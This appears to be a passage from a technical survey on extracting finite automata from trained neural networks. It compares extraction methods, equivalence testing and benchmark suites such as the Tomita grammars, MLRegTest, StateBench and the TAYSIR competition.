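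This does not explain all of the poor results for L*. A faithful copy of a network with 87% accuracy should also score about 87%, so an automaton that scores far below its network does not describe it well. The clearest examples are the bracket languages, on which LSTMs and GRUs reached nearly 100% accuracy. Many of the automata that L* extracted from these networks scored below 50%, so their fidelity was about 50% at best. Dave and colleagues observe that L* depended heavily on its initial counterexamples, which suits these languages badly. No DFA can recognise these languages exactly, so both methods could only approximate them.

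The results on network type are easier to interpret than those on extraction method. O2RNNs gave the most consistent automata on the Tomita grammars. On the bracket languages, their automata were generally better than those from GRUs, even though the GRUs were more accurate. This agrees with the earlier finding of Wang and colleagues that second-order networks are the easiest to extract automata from. Giles was on both teams, but the teams used different network sizes, training data and choices of K.

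### Why two comparisons favour different methods

Marzouk found L* better on every measure, including running time, while Dave and colleagues prefer clustering. Their experiments differ in several ways, any of which could affect the ranking.

| | Marzouk | Dave and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 50, 100 or 150 | 2 to 25 |
| Accuracy of the networks | Above 99% in training and 85% in testing | Mixed, with half of the Tomita networks stopped below 90% |
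| Grammars with detailed results | 1, 4 and 7 | Mainly 3, 5, 6 and 7 |
| Automaton used for clustering | The one from 15 clusters | The best of five |
| Score | Recovery of the true machine | Accuracy, its spread and the number of states |

Network size probably explains part of the disagreement, since Marzouk's success rate for k-means halved as networks grew from 50 to 150 units, and Dave and colleagues used much smaller networks. Accuracy probably matters too, because L* can represent a network that has learned its language with a small automaton, but may need hundreds of states for a network with many errors.

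An experiment could separate these causes by running both methods on the same networks, at several sizes and levels of accuracy, with one attempt each. It would also need to record how often each automaton agrees with its network. Marzouk discusses this measure but tabulates only running times and success rates, and Dave and colleagues report accuracy on the target. Their results therefore don't show which method describes an imperfect network more faithfully.

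## Searching for disagreements after extraction has stopped

An extraction stops when its search for counterexamples finds nothing more or its time runs out. A different search may still find a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and one such string proves that the automaton does not fully describe the network. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran searches of this kind on networks trained on the Tomita grammars. For grammar 3, two established methods returned five states, the size of the true machine. With their own search, the extraction continued beyond those five states and ended with an automaton of 3,945 states.

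### Testing from the states of the current automaton

The search comes from conformance testing, a branch of software engineering that checks whether a device meets its specification. The specification is a finite-state machine, and the tester can only feed inputs to the device and observe the outputs. For an equivalence query, the current automaton serves as the specification and the network as the device.

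The random-W method builds each test string from three parts. For grammar 4 ("no 000"), where states 0, 1 and 2 count the 0s at the end of the string, one test might look like this:

1. Pick a state and write a string that reaches it. For state 2, this is 00.
2. Add a random walk, which is a stretch of random symbols such as 1101. The automaton is now in state 0.
3. Add a string that tells states apart. Three are enough here: the empty string separates the sink from the other states, 0 separates state 2 from states 0 and 1, and 00 separates state 1 from state 0. The method picks one at random, say 00.

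The result is 00110100, which the automaton accepts. If the network rejects it, the string is a counterexample. The method runs a fixed number of such tests from every state.

The last part exposes mistakes that have not yet affected the network's answer. For example, if the network treats 001101 as if it ended in a 0, it still correctly accepts that string but wrongly rejects it once 00 is appended. The first part helps when random strings rarely stay in the interesting states. On grammar 7, a random string reaches the sink after eight symbols on average, and the rest only tests whether the network keeps rejecting.

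The older W-method tries every combination instead of random ones, which lets it offer a guarantee. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that a device must be equivalent to the specification if it passes all the tests and has no more states than the specification. The number of tests grows only polynomially. But the guarantee never covers a wrong candidate from L*, because such a candidate always has fewer states than the network's language needs.

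A test suite that allows for extra states must insert every possible string, up to a length equal to the number of extra states, in the middle of its tests. In the earlier example of a network that has learned parity only up to 20 symbols, the network's language needs 41 states and the candidate has two, so a complete test would take more than three trillion strings. The tester would also have to know in advance that the language needs 41 states. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) points out that without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough, because there is always a different machine that passes them all.

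The random-W method gives up the W-method's guarantee so that the number of tests stays manageable. There is some evidence that structured tests are still worthwhile without the guarantee. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) cites experiments in which W-method tests were much better than random tests at detecting faults, even faults the guarantee doesn't cover.

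### Three searches on seven networks

Muškardin and colleagues trained recurrent networks with two layers of 50 units until the networks classified every training and validation string correctly. They then ran L* with three equivalence checks, each with a limit of 500 seconds. The refinement-based check, by Weiss and colleagues, compares the L* automaton with a second automaton built from regions of the hidden states. The PAC check draws random strings, and the model-guided check uses the random-W method.

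| Grammar | States of the true machine | Refinement-based | PAC sampling | Model-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* never adds unnecessary states, so the network for grammar 3 distinguishes at least 3,945 classes of strings, and the five-state machine cannot describe it completely. For every grammar except 4, model-guided testing found strings that the network misclassifies. The team reports that the networks were very accurate on strings up to the lengths used in training, which suggests that most of the errors are on longer strings.

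For Grammar 3, the true machine is clearly not faithful to the network, because only the larger automaton reflects the network's mistakes. Recovery scores in other studies could hide the same problem, because a search that stops at the true machine would miss any remaining disagreements with the network.

All three methods agree on grammar 4, perhaps because the network learned the language completely. But the test strings may instead have been too short to expose an error, since the grammar 4 network in Wang and colleagues' 2017 experiments failed only on long strings.

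Two entries in the refinement-based column do not fit the team's claim that this search missed only the counterexamples caused by network errors. The automaton for grammar 7 has two states, too few to represent the target. The automaton for grammar 5 has one state too many, which would require a network error, but the team says that this search found network errors only for grammar 6.

Stopping too early is a known weakness of the refinement-based check. Weiss and colleagues normally guard against this by first splitting the hidden states finely and by testing some random strings before they accept an automaton. They removed both safeguards in an experiment on random languages whose true automata had ten states. For LSTMs with 500 hidden units, the extracted automata then averaged 1.7 states and agreed with the network on about 55% of strings. With the safeguards, the extracted automata had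 ten states and agreed with the network completely. A weak check can therefore produce an automaton that is too small even when the network has learned the language perfectly.

### The cost of refuting the true machine

In a separate run on grammar 3, the team counted the tests needed to refute each automaton that L* proposed.

| Round | States, random testing | Tests to refute | States, guided testing | Tests to refute |
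|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 (true machine) | 33,929 | 5 (true machine) | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | Not refuted | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | – | – | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | – | – | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | – | – | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | – | – | 431 | Not refuted |

Both searches reached the true machine within 13 tests, then needed far more to find a counterexample to it. After that, guided testing again needed few tests, because its first counterexample had added states to the automaton for the region where the network goes wrong, and later tests could start from those states. Random strings had to reach that region by chance each time.

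The gap between 1,428 and 33,929 could be due to chance. If both kinds of test were equally likely to expose an error, a gap at least this large in favour of guided testing would still occur in about 4% of such pairs of runs. The guided strings may also have been longer, which could explain part of the gap. Starting from a chosen state saves little here, because all five states lie within three symbols of the start.

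The random search also ran more tests than a standard PAC check would have. For its PAC experiment on parentheses, the team set the error bound to 0.001 and the failure probability to 0.01. With those settings, the third equivalence query would have ended after 6,685 tests, and the extraction would have returned the true machine. This may be why PAC sampling gave five states in the main experiment and 46 here.

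### Parentheses and email addresses

Muškardin and colleagues also tried to refute finished automata for balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. They trained the networks on strings nested to a limited depth, such as five levels, and got similar results with other limits.

PAC sampling found two counterexamples and then accepted the automaton. The random-W method refuted that automaton six times, using 15 to 354 tests (166 on average). If the automaton met its error bound of 0.001, random testing would have needed at least 1,000 tests on average to find a counterexample. The PAC guarantee can still be correct, because random strings over 28 symbols seldom contain nested brackets.

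A second guided search needed only 1 to 14 tests to find a counterexample. It builds a string one symbol at a time and, with a chosen probability such as 80%, picks a symbol that moves the automaton to a different state. This suits the language because only the brackets should change the state. The search found counterexamples just as easily for the automaton from refinement-based extraction. The random-W method took between 0.4 and 4.8 seconds per counterexample, and the second search took at most 0.03 seconds.

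The published strings suggest that most of these counterexamples are errors in the automata, although the team describes many of them as network errors. Of the 24 strings, 23 are correctly balanced and have at least three levels of nesting. The counterexamples found during extraction had at most two levels, so the automata were probably too shallow and the network was right. The remaining string, a((j)))e)(((, is unbalanced. These experiments show that the extractions stopped too early, but they provide little evidence of how often the networks were wrong.

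Weiss and colleagues had already found errors in networks with perfect training accuracy. Their parentheses network classified about 44,600 training strings correctly, but their search found an unbalanced string that it accepted. A network for simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. The search found each of these in less than four seconds, while random sampling found no errors in either network within 400 seconds.

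Finding these errors did not lead to a good automaton. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton for the email network, and its agreement with the network on the training set was close to chance.

### Does a larger automaton describe the network better?

Muškardin and colleagues conclude that model-guided testing gave the largest automata and therefore the most accurate ones. In L*, every counterexample adds at least one state, and every state is supported by the network's outputs, so they argue that a larger automaton captures more of the network's behaviour. They acknowledge that size is not an ideal measure, because two unfinished automata can each cover behaviour that the other misses, so they added the refutation experiments.

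The argument gives a valid lower bound on the complexity of the network's language, but the larger automaton does not necessarily agree with the network on more strings. L* infers some of an unfinished automaton's transitions from limited evidence, and one wrong transition can make it misclassify many strings. The 500-second limit probably cut off the runs that reached thousands of states, so those sizes partly depend on the computer's speed.

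The sizes also vary a great deal. Guided testing on grammar 3 ended with 3,945 states in one experiment and 431 in another. The team repeated its experiments and shows a run close to the average for each, but does not report the spread. Its comparison omits agreement rates, which would test the claim directly.

Weiss and colleagues measured agreement as automata grew. They used LSTMs with 50 hidden units that had only partly learned their languages, with an average accuracy of 74%. When extraction was limited to 50 seconds, the automata averaged 116 states and agreed with the network on 84% of random ten-symbol strings. With 1,000 seconds, they averaged 810 states and 89% agreement. The larger automata were more faithful, but only by five percentage points, despite having seven times as many states.

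In other experiments the larger automaton was worse. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, started from random DFAs with 20 to 60 states and altered some of their answers in one of two ways. The first flips the answer for each string with a small probability and then keeps it fixed. The second assigns a number to each symbol and also accepts every string whose numbers add up to zero or less. They then extracted an automaton from the altered answers, using a variant of L* with PAC sampling for at most 250 rounds.

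The table shows how often each pair disagreed on random strings with an average length of 99 symbols.

| Alteration | Original DFA and altered device | Extracted automaton and altered device | Extracted automaton and original DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 1% | 1% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| Random flips, 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.103% | 0.006% |
| Counter, larger effect | 1.24% | 2.05% | 2.59% |
| Counter, smaller effect | 0.143% | 0.121% | 0.209% |

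The extracted automata usually had about twice as many states as the original DFAs. With 1% random flips, the original DFA had 99% fidelity to the altered device, while the larger extracted automaton had less than 87%. With 0.1% flips, the extraction nearly undid the alteration. The extracted automaton was slightly more faithful than the original DFA only when the counter had a small effect, because it had then learned part of the alteration.

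A trained network's errors are probably more like the counter's changes than the random flips, because they come from a fixed calculation and the grammar 3 run found new ones quickly once it was searching in the right place. Even so, Ye and colleagues found only a small gain in the favourable case, and a loss when the counter changed more answers.

Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton grow very large without helping it generalise, so they always give L* the shortest one available. The random walk in the random-W method makes long counterexamples more likely.

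When extraction runs out of time, the resulting automaton can disagree with the network on many strings. A more recent method, described by Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, stops after ten seconds, or earlier if ten refinements in a row produce no counterexample. One of their languages contains the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1, which takes 32 states to recognise. The LSTM had 99% accuracy on this language, but the 28-state automaton extracted from it agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of strings. On most of their other languages, agreement was 100%. However, they searched for counterexamples and measured agreement only on strings up to the maximum training length (15 symbols for two-letter alphabets), so they would have missed disagreements on longer strings.

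### Hidden errors or unreadable detail

On one reading of the grammar 3 result, the small machine leaves out some of the network's real behaviour, and anyone who used it to predict the network would be wrong on strings that a guided search finds in seconds. Muškardin and colleagues warn that a PAC guarantee can give a "false sense of security" when real inputs are not distributed like the test strings. Good test scores can mislead in the same way, even with large datasets. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Gorman and Sproat, who trained a network on 22 million examples to convert written numbers. It made no mistakes on 2.2 million development examples but made a few on a new set of 240,000.

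The other reading is that the small machine captures nearly everything that matters on likely inputs. Random testing needed 33,929 strings to find one disagreement with the five-state machine, which suggests a fidelity of about 99.997% on such strings, though this is a rough estimate from a single run. The 3,940 additional states could raise that fidelity by only about 0.003 percentage points, and the resulting diagram would have 7,890 transitions.

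An automaton can itself be too complex to understand. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) address this by explaining one decision at a time. They find the smallest sets of symbols in a string that account for the automaton's answer, and the smallest changes that would reverse it. This could make a large extracted automaton usable without anyone reading its diagram, but the explanations would apply to the network only where it agrees with the automaton.

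Another option is to remove states that contribute little. Ye and colleagues save the automaton every ten rounds and, at the end, return the smallest saved version that is close enough to the final one. When the extraction had brought the automaton closer to the original DFA, this removed about a third of the states with little loss of accuracy.

The errors can also have a simpler description than the complete automaton. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* presents a method that searches for strings that violate a stated requirement, then repeats a loop in the automaton to turn one short error into a family of longer ones. A rule such as "the network goes wrong whenever this part repeats" is much easier to use than an automaton with thousands of states.

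The evidence for grammar 3 suggests that the five-state machine describes the network's behavior on random strings very well but its errors poorly. The 3,945 states show how complicated the network's language is, but nobody has shown that the larger automaton predicts the network better. It would be more useful to report the small automaton with the shortest known counterexamples, any pattern they share, and the number, lengths and type of tests used to find them.

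## Larger artificial test suites

The Tomita grammars use two symbols and at most five states. Researchers have since built suites with larger machines, bigger alphabets and more varied rules, all with a known true machine. They have used most of these suites only to test whether networks can learn the languages, but have also used the first two below, random automata and a numeric version of the Tomita grammars, to test extraction.

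### Random automata

Weiss and colleagues generated 54 random minimal DFAs, trained one network on each, and ran their refinement-based version of L* with a 30-second limit. The largest DFAs had ten states and a three-letter alphabet. The table shows how often the automata extracted for these largest DFAs agreed with their networks on random strings, averaged over three languages per row.

| Network | Hidden units | States of the three automata | Length 10 | Length 50 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
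|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.96% | 99.83% | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| GRU | 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 100% | 99.93% | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| GRU | 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 99.93% | 100% | 99.90% |
| LSTM | 50 | 10, 10, 10 | 99.96% | 99.96% | 99.90% | 99.90% |
| LSTM | 100 | 10, 10, 11 | 99.96% | 99.93% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| LSTM | 500 | 10, 9, 10 | 92.30% | 92.80% | 93.70% | 93.43% |

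String length has almost no effect on agreement. One missing state can reduce agreement far more than 145 extra states, probably because random strings often visit every state of a random machine. If the two ten-state automata in the last row agreed completely with their networks, the nine-state one agreed on only about 77% of ten-symbol strings. The row containing the 155-state automaton never falls below 99.8%.

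The other 36 languages had five states and either three or five letters:

| True machine | Automata with the right number of states | Runs that hit the time limit | Largest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 3 letters | 15 of 18 | 0 | 6 states |
| 5 states, 5 letters | 10 of 18 | 10 | 150 states |
| 10 states, 3 letters | 11 of 18 | 12 | 155 states |

Weiss and colleagues write that 36 of the 54 extractions reached equivalence on the target language. The same number of automata had the right number of states. But 22 runs hit the time limit, so at most 32 can have finished. Some of the 36 must therefore come from runs where the search for counterexamples was still going when time ran out.

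The time limit may even have helped recovery. The automaton had the right number of states in 8 of 18 runs on networks with 50 hidden units and in 17 of 18 on networks with 500, the opposite of the trend Marzouk found. Larger networks are slower to query, so the search had less chance to find their mistakes before time ran out. Seven of the eight 500-unit runs that hit the limit stopped at the right size, compared with two of the ten 50-unit runs that hit it. The larger networks may also have learned their languages better, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

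For comparison, Weiss and colleagues applied the older equal-interval method to the same networks. They used two intervals per dimension, which gives 2^50 cells (about 10^15) even with only 50 dimensions. After 50 seconds, the automata for the ten-state languages had between 586 and 4,598 states and were still incomplete. The automata extracted from GRUs with 50 units could process only 16% of ten-symbol strings to the end, and no strings of 50 symbols.

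This shows that dividing every dimension is impractical, but it does not test k-means, which the team used only on the parentheses and email networks. With up to 100 clusters, k-means produced automata that approximated the language of balanced parentheses nested up to three levels deep, but they also accepted some unbalanced strings.

### Tomita grammars with numbers as symbols

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* introduces "Tomita 2.0", in which each symbol is a real number between −10 and 10. Negative numbers stand for one of the two symbols in the original Tomita languages, and the rest stand for the other. Language 4, for example, excludes any sequence with three negative numbers in a row.

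The extraction method is a form of state merging in which each transition carries an interval of numbers. The interval widens whenever a new number of the same kind takes the same path.

The networks scored 100% on all seven languages, and the automata agreed with them completely. The automata had 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 states, which are the correct sizes if the sink state is not counted. These results replace those of an earlier workshop version, which contained programming errors.

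The languages are easier than their infinite alphabet suggests, because the method needs the numbers divided into groups before it starts, and a split at zero turns each language into an ordinary Tomita grammar. They are therefore a weak test of whether extraction can find the boundary a network uses. For example, a network might put its boundary at −0.01 instead of 0, but if the test values are spread evenly over the range, only one in 2,000 falls between those two points.

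### MLRegTest and its four test sets

Van der Poel and colleagues designed the 1,800 languages in MLRegTest around what a network has to remember, whereas random machines are not built to require any particular kind of memory. They sorted the languages into 16 classes along two dimensions.

One dimension is the kind of pattern. A substring consists of neighbouring symbols, while a subsequence keeps their order but allows gaps. A tier pattern ignores all symbols outside a chosen set, so on the tier {a, e} the string daceba becomes aea. The other dimension is the logic that combines the patterns:

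| Rule | Example | Tomita grammars of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid certain substrings | No aa | 1, 4 |
| Forbid certain subsequences | No a followed later by another a | 1, 7 |
| Combine conditions | If aa occurs, ab must occur too | – |
| Count up to a limit | At least two occurrences of aa | – |
| Count in a cycle | An even number of a's | 5, 6 |

Grammar 7 fits the second row because it accepts exactly the strings without the subsequence 1, 0, 1, 0. A network can check for forbidden substrings using a short window of recent symbols, but the other rules can depend on symbols that are arbitrarily far apart.

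Most classes have ten basic patterns, which the team combined with alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 letters and pattern lengths of 2, 4 and 6. The minimal DFAs have from 2 to 613 states, with a median of 11. A program checked that no language also fit a simpler class than its own.

The team warns against generating automata at random. On average, 88% of the automata they generated this way described languages defined only by forbidden substrings, one of the simplest classes. But these automata were very dense, with each letter having a 50% chance of leading from any state to any other. A DFA has only one transition per state and letter, and van der Poel and colleagues found that sparser automata were much less likely to be so simple. The warning may therefore not apply to the random DFAs in the extraction experiments above.

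Each language has training strings of 20 to 29 symbols and four test sets. The two short sets use strings of the same lengths as the training data, and the two long sets use strings of 31 to 50 symbols. In each length range, one set contains random strings and the other contains adversarial pairs, each with an accepted string and a rejected string that differ by one edit.

The team built the pairs by chaining three machines. The first accepts only strings outside the language, the second makes exactly one insertion, deletion or replacement, and the third accepts only strings in the language that have the required length. Each path through the chain gives a rejected string and an accepted string one edit away. The team weighted the paths equally and drew 50,000 different pairs for each set, leaving out all training strings.

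They then trained 21,600 networks, one for each combination of language, architecture and training set size. The table gives their average accuracy. (The bottom row is the paper's own overall average, which differs slightly from the mean of the rows above.)

| Network | Short random | Long random | Short adversarial | Long adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
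| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| All | 94.4% | 88.8% | 78.1% | 73.4% |

Switching from random strings to adversarial pairs lowers the overall score by about 16 points, while switching to longer strings lowers it by about 5. All four tests used the same networks, so only the test distribution changed. The ranking of the architectures is less reliable, because the GRUs were trained with a learning rate 100 times that of the others.

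Van der Poel and colleagues tested only learning, and extraction from networks trained on MLRegTest came with the TAYSIR competition. Based on the learning scores, if an extraction method returned the correct target automaton for every simple RNN, the automata would agree with their networks on an average of 66% of the long adversarial strings and 95% of the short random ones.

### FLaRe and the choice of string length

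*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) addresses the sampling problem. Its suite, FLaRe, has 18 languages, seven of them regular. It too tests only learning, not extraction.

For a regular language, the program starts with a random walk through the true machine that gives every available transition, and stopping where the machine accepts, an equal chance. It picks a length first and then steers the walk so that it ends at that length. Let R_q(n) be the probability that a walk from state q stops after exactly n more symbols. Then R_q(0) is the chance of stopping at q, and

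R_q(n) = Σ_x p(x | q) · R_{q·x}(n−1),

where q·x is the state that symbol x leads to. With n symbols left, the program chooses x with probability p(x | q) · R_{q·x}(n−1) / R_q(n). A single computation covers every length up to 500.

This steering largely fixes the problem for the language of strings over a 64-letter alphabet that contain aa, where a plain walk puts most occurrences of aa at the end. In steered strings of length 20, the first aa is about three-quarters as likely to be at the beginning as at the end. Unlike MLRegTest, the method does not make all strings of the same length equally likely.

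Half of the examples are outside the language. The program creates them either as random strings or by making a few random edits to an accepted string, and it discards any that turn out to belong to the language. Butoi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 500. These are average accuracies over ten training runs:

| Language | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
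|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that begin with 1 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Parity | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| Repetitions of 01 | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| Moves around a five-position cycle, then the final position | 84% | 93% | 90% |

The first two rows are a test of the earlier objection to ranking languages by entropy or average edit distance. The two languages are equally hard by both measures, yet transformers nearly solve the first and do little better than chance on the second. The gap is much smaller for LSTMs, whose results varied widely between runs. The third language is Tomita grammar 2 with the symbols swapped, so a transformer can fail on long inputs even when the language has only one accepted string at every even length.

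On the cycle language, the best network of each type reached 93%. All of them did poorly on strings that had the right format but the wrong final position, which requires keeping track of the moves to detect. The transformer's errors on repetitions of 01 also clustered on strings one or two edits away from an accepted one.

### RegBench and "DFA accuracy"

In the suites described so far, a network learns one language during training. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RegBench, which presents a new language in every input. The network reads 10 to 20 strings from an unknown automaton and predicts each next symbol as it goes. The test automata differ from those used in training.

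A program generates each automaton as follows:

1. It picks 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols.
2. It gives each state one to four outgoing transitions, with different symbols and different destinations. All other symbols lead to a sink.
3. It minimises the result.
4. It gives the remaining legal transitions from each state equal probability and draws strings of 1 to 50 symbols.

Akyürek and colleagues measure how often the network's most probable next symbol is legal, which *ZeroS* (2026) calls "DFA accuracy". Vafa and colleagues found this same next-token test too easy to pass, so *ZeroS* goes too far in describing it as a direct measure of how faithfully the model has internalised the language.

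The second RegBench measure, total variation distance, is stricter. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Suppose the legal next symbols are *a* and *b*, each with a true probability of 0.5, and the network assigns probability 1 to *a*. Its DFA accuracy is 100%, but its total variation distance is 0.5. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses this distance for its main RegBench comparison.

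By this distance, a 12-layer transformer's predictions over the first 100 symbols were 0.36 from the true automaton's but only 0.21 from those of a model that counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last two. A small network that adjusted such counts came within 0.16 of the transformer. The transformer seems to rely more on counting short patterns than on working out the automaton. However, 100 symbols are often too few to identify the automaton, so even an ideal predictor would differ from it.

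The generator may encourage this strategy. Each state has few legal symbols, so the last two or three symbols often reveal the current state and long memory is rarely necessary. Researchers have used RegBench to test learning, not extraction. Akyürek and colleagues fit an automaton as a baseline, but to the example strings rather than to the network.

### State tracking in current language models

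*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests whether large language models can work out the final values of variables from a list of assignments. Its four levels of problems correspond to classes of finite automata.

| Level | Typical update | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once to a fixed value | 0.08 |
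| Aperiodic | Overwrite a variable with a new value | 0.08 |
| Soluble | Add to a variable, wrapping round at a maximum | 0.76 |
| General finite | Swap two variables | 0.75 |

Sensitivity is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. It is high for the last two levels because an early mistake carries through to the end, which is also why parity is hard.

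Tomita grammars 5 and 6 belong to the third level because they count in cycles. None of the seven Tomita grammars can belong to the fourth and hardest level, which requires at least five states besides any sink. For a similar reason, StateBench problems that swap only 2 or 4 variables formally belong to the third level, and only those with 8 or 16 variables reach the fourth.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths but failed on much longer inputs, and they did not fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, stayed accurate at all lengths on the first three levels. On the fourth, its better variant stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

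The benchmark also tests models without special training. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models reached about 90% accuracy on the second level and performed at chance on the fourth. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the last two fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The wording of a problem also affects scores. The researchers wrote each problem in six formats, such as spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms. Small pretrained models had nearly perfect scores on first-level problems in one format, but scored close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions. A score can therefore reflect both how well a model reads the text and how well it tracks the state.

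StateBench offers some evidence that these tasks resemble real ones. The researchers measured sensitivity in short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and found peaks at both very low and very high values, so some ordinary code seems to need the harder kind of tracking. But nobody has used StateBench for extraction, and a complete automaton would rarely be readable, because even four variables with ten possible values each have 10,000 joint states.

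### Which features researchers have varied separately

An automaton's number of states, the most obvious measure of difficulty, predicts little about how well networks learn its language. Across MLRegTest, its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.10. On the two-state parity language with 16 letters and 1,000 training strings, LSTMs and simple RNNs scored at chance on long adversarial strings, while a GRU scored 99.96%. The random automata do isolate the effect of the number of states on extraction. With three letters, doubling the states from five to ten raised the number of runs that hit the time limit from none to 12 of 18.

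Larger alphabets made extraction from the random automata slower, but average accuracy on MLRegTest rose from 81% with 4 letters to 86% with 64. This is probably because each new letter in a random DFA adds its own transitions to learn, while many of the added letters in MLRegTest play no special role in the pattern. The number of letters that behave differently is therefore more informative than alphabet size.

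The kind of memory a language needs seems to be more informative. On MLRegTest, languages that count in cycles averaged 78%, compared with 83–85% for the other levels of logic. Languages based on substrings were only about two points easier than those based on subsequences or tiers. These comparisons also vary the patterns and machine sizes. StateBench isolates the kind of update better because it derives all four versions of a problem from one source and keeps the variables and assignment positions the same. MLRegTest also varies pattern length, but its main comparisons average over it.

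None of these suites varies class balance independently of other factors. MLRegTest and FLaRe fix it at half accepted and half rejected strings. Researchers could test its effect without new networks by keeping each network and its extracted automaton fixed and changing only the share of accepted strings in the test set.

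## The TAYSIR competition

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who tested an extraction method had also trained the networks and knew the target languages. In the TAYSIR competition of spring 2023, the organisers trained the networks, and other teams tried to replace each one with a simpler model, called a surrogate, without knowing the target language. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe the design and results in *TAYSIR Competition*.

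### Design and scoring

Track 1 had 11 networks that accept or reject strings, and Track 2 had 10 language models, which give a probability for each possible next symbol. The organisers picked them from more than 10,000 networks they had trained for the competition. Teams could look inside the networks or just query them, and could submit any kind of model as a surrogate. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted one.

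Each team received the network and its validation data, usually about a tenth of the dataset. The test strings stayed hidden, but according to TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023), a team saw its test score after every submission and could submit 20 times a day. Teams could therefore use test scores to choose between surrogates, which makes the best results slightly optimistic.

The overall score, where lower is better, was

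score = ½ · C · error + ¼ · (surrogate's memory / network's memory) + ¼ · (surrogate's time / network's time).

In Track 1, C is 1 and the error is the share of test strings on which the surrogate and the network disagree, so it equals 1 minus fidelity. The error does not depend on the target's labels.

The competition used memory to measure simplicity, but most of the memory measured was software overhead. Eyraud and colleagues admit that an empty model that always returned the same answer used 120 MB, and that this overhead changed with the version of the libraries. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), who won the competition, write in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* that an automaton with 1,000 states and ten symbols needs only 37 kB. Their entries used 120 MiB for a two-state automaton and 122 MiB for one with 7,708 states.

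The overhead still decided rankings. On task 1.2, the team kawa_yo came first with 89 MiB, although its surrogate made one error and two rivals made none. Its lead over the winners' 120 MiB entry counted as much as 4.5 percentage points of error.

The choice of tasks also limits what the results can show. The organisers dropped datasets on which no network did well, as well as networks that their own baseline extractor copied almost perfectly. For Track 1, this baseline is a k-means method that follows the network's transitions from the centre of each cluster. Its error of about 50% on tasks 1.2 to 1.6 is poor evidence against clustering, because the tasks on which it worked were removed. Five of the ten recurrent networks in Track 1 are also bidirectional, so their hidden states depend on later symbols as well as earlier ones, which makes them a bad match for the states of a DFA.

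### Seven networks trained on MLRegTest languages

Tasks 1.1 to 1.7 use languages from MLRegTest. The winners used L* and a related algorithm with model-guided testing. The runners-up, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, used L* with PAC sampling (*Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, 2023).

| Task | Network's accuracy | Error, Muškardin | States, Muškardin | Error, Mayr | States, Mayr |
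|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 7,708 | 8.4% | 38,400 |
| 1.2 | 99.8% | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.3 | 100% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 99.9% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.6 | 99.7% | 0.002% | 18 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 1.7 | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The error rates are all multiples of 0.001%, so each test set apparently had 100,000 strings. Eyraud and colleagues do not state which of MLRegTest's test sets they used, so the strings may not have included the adversarial pairs.

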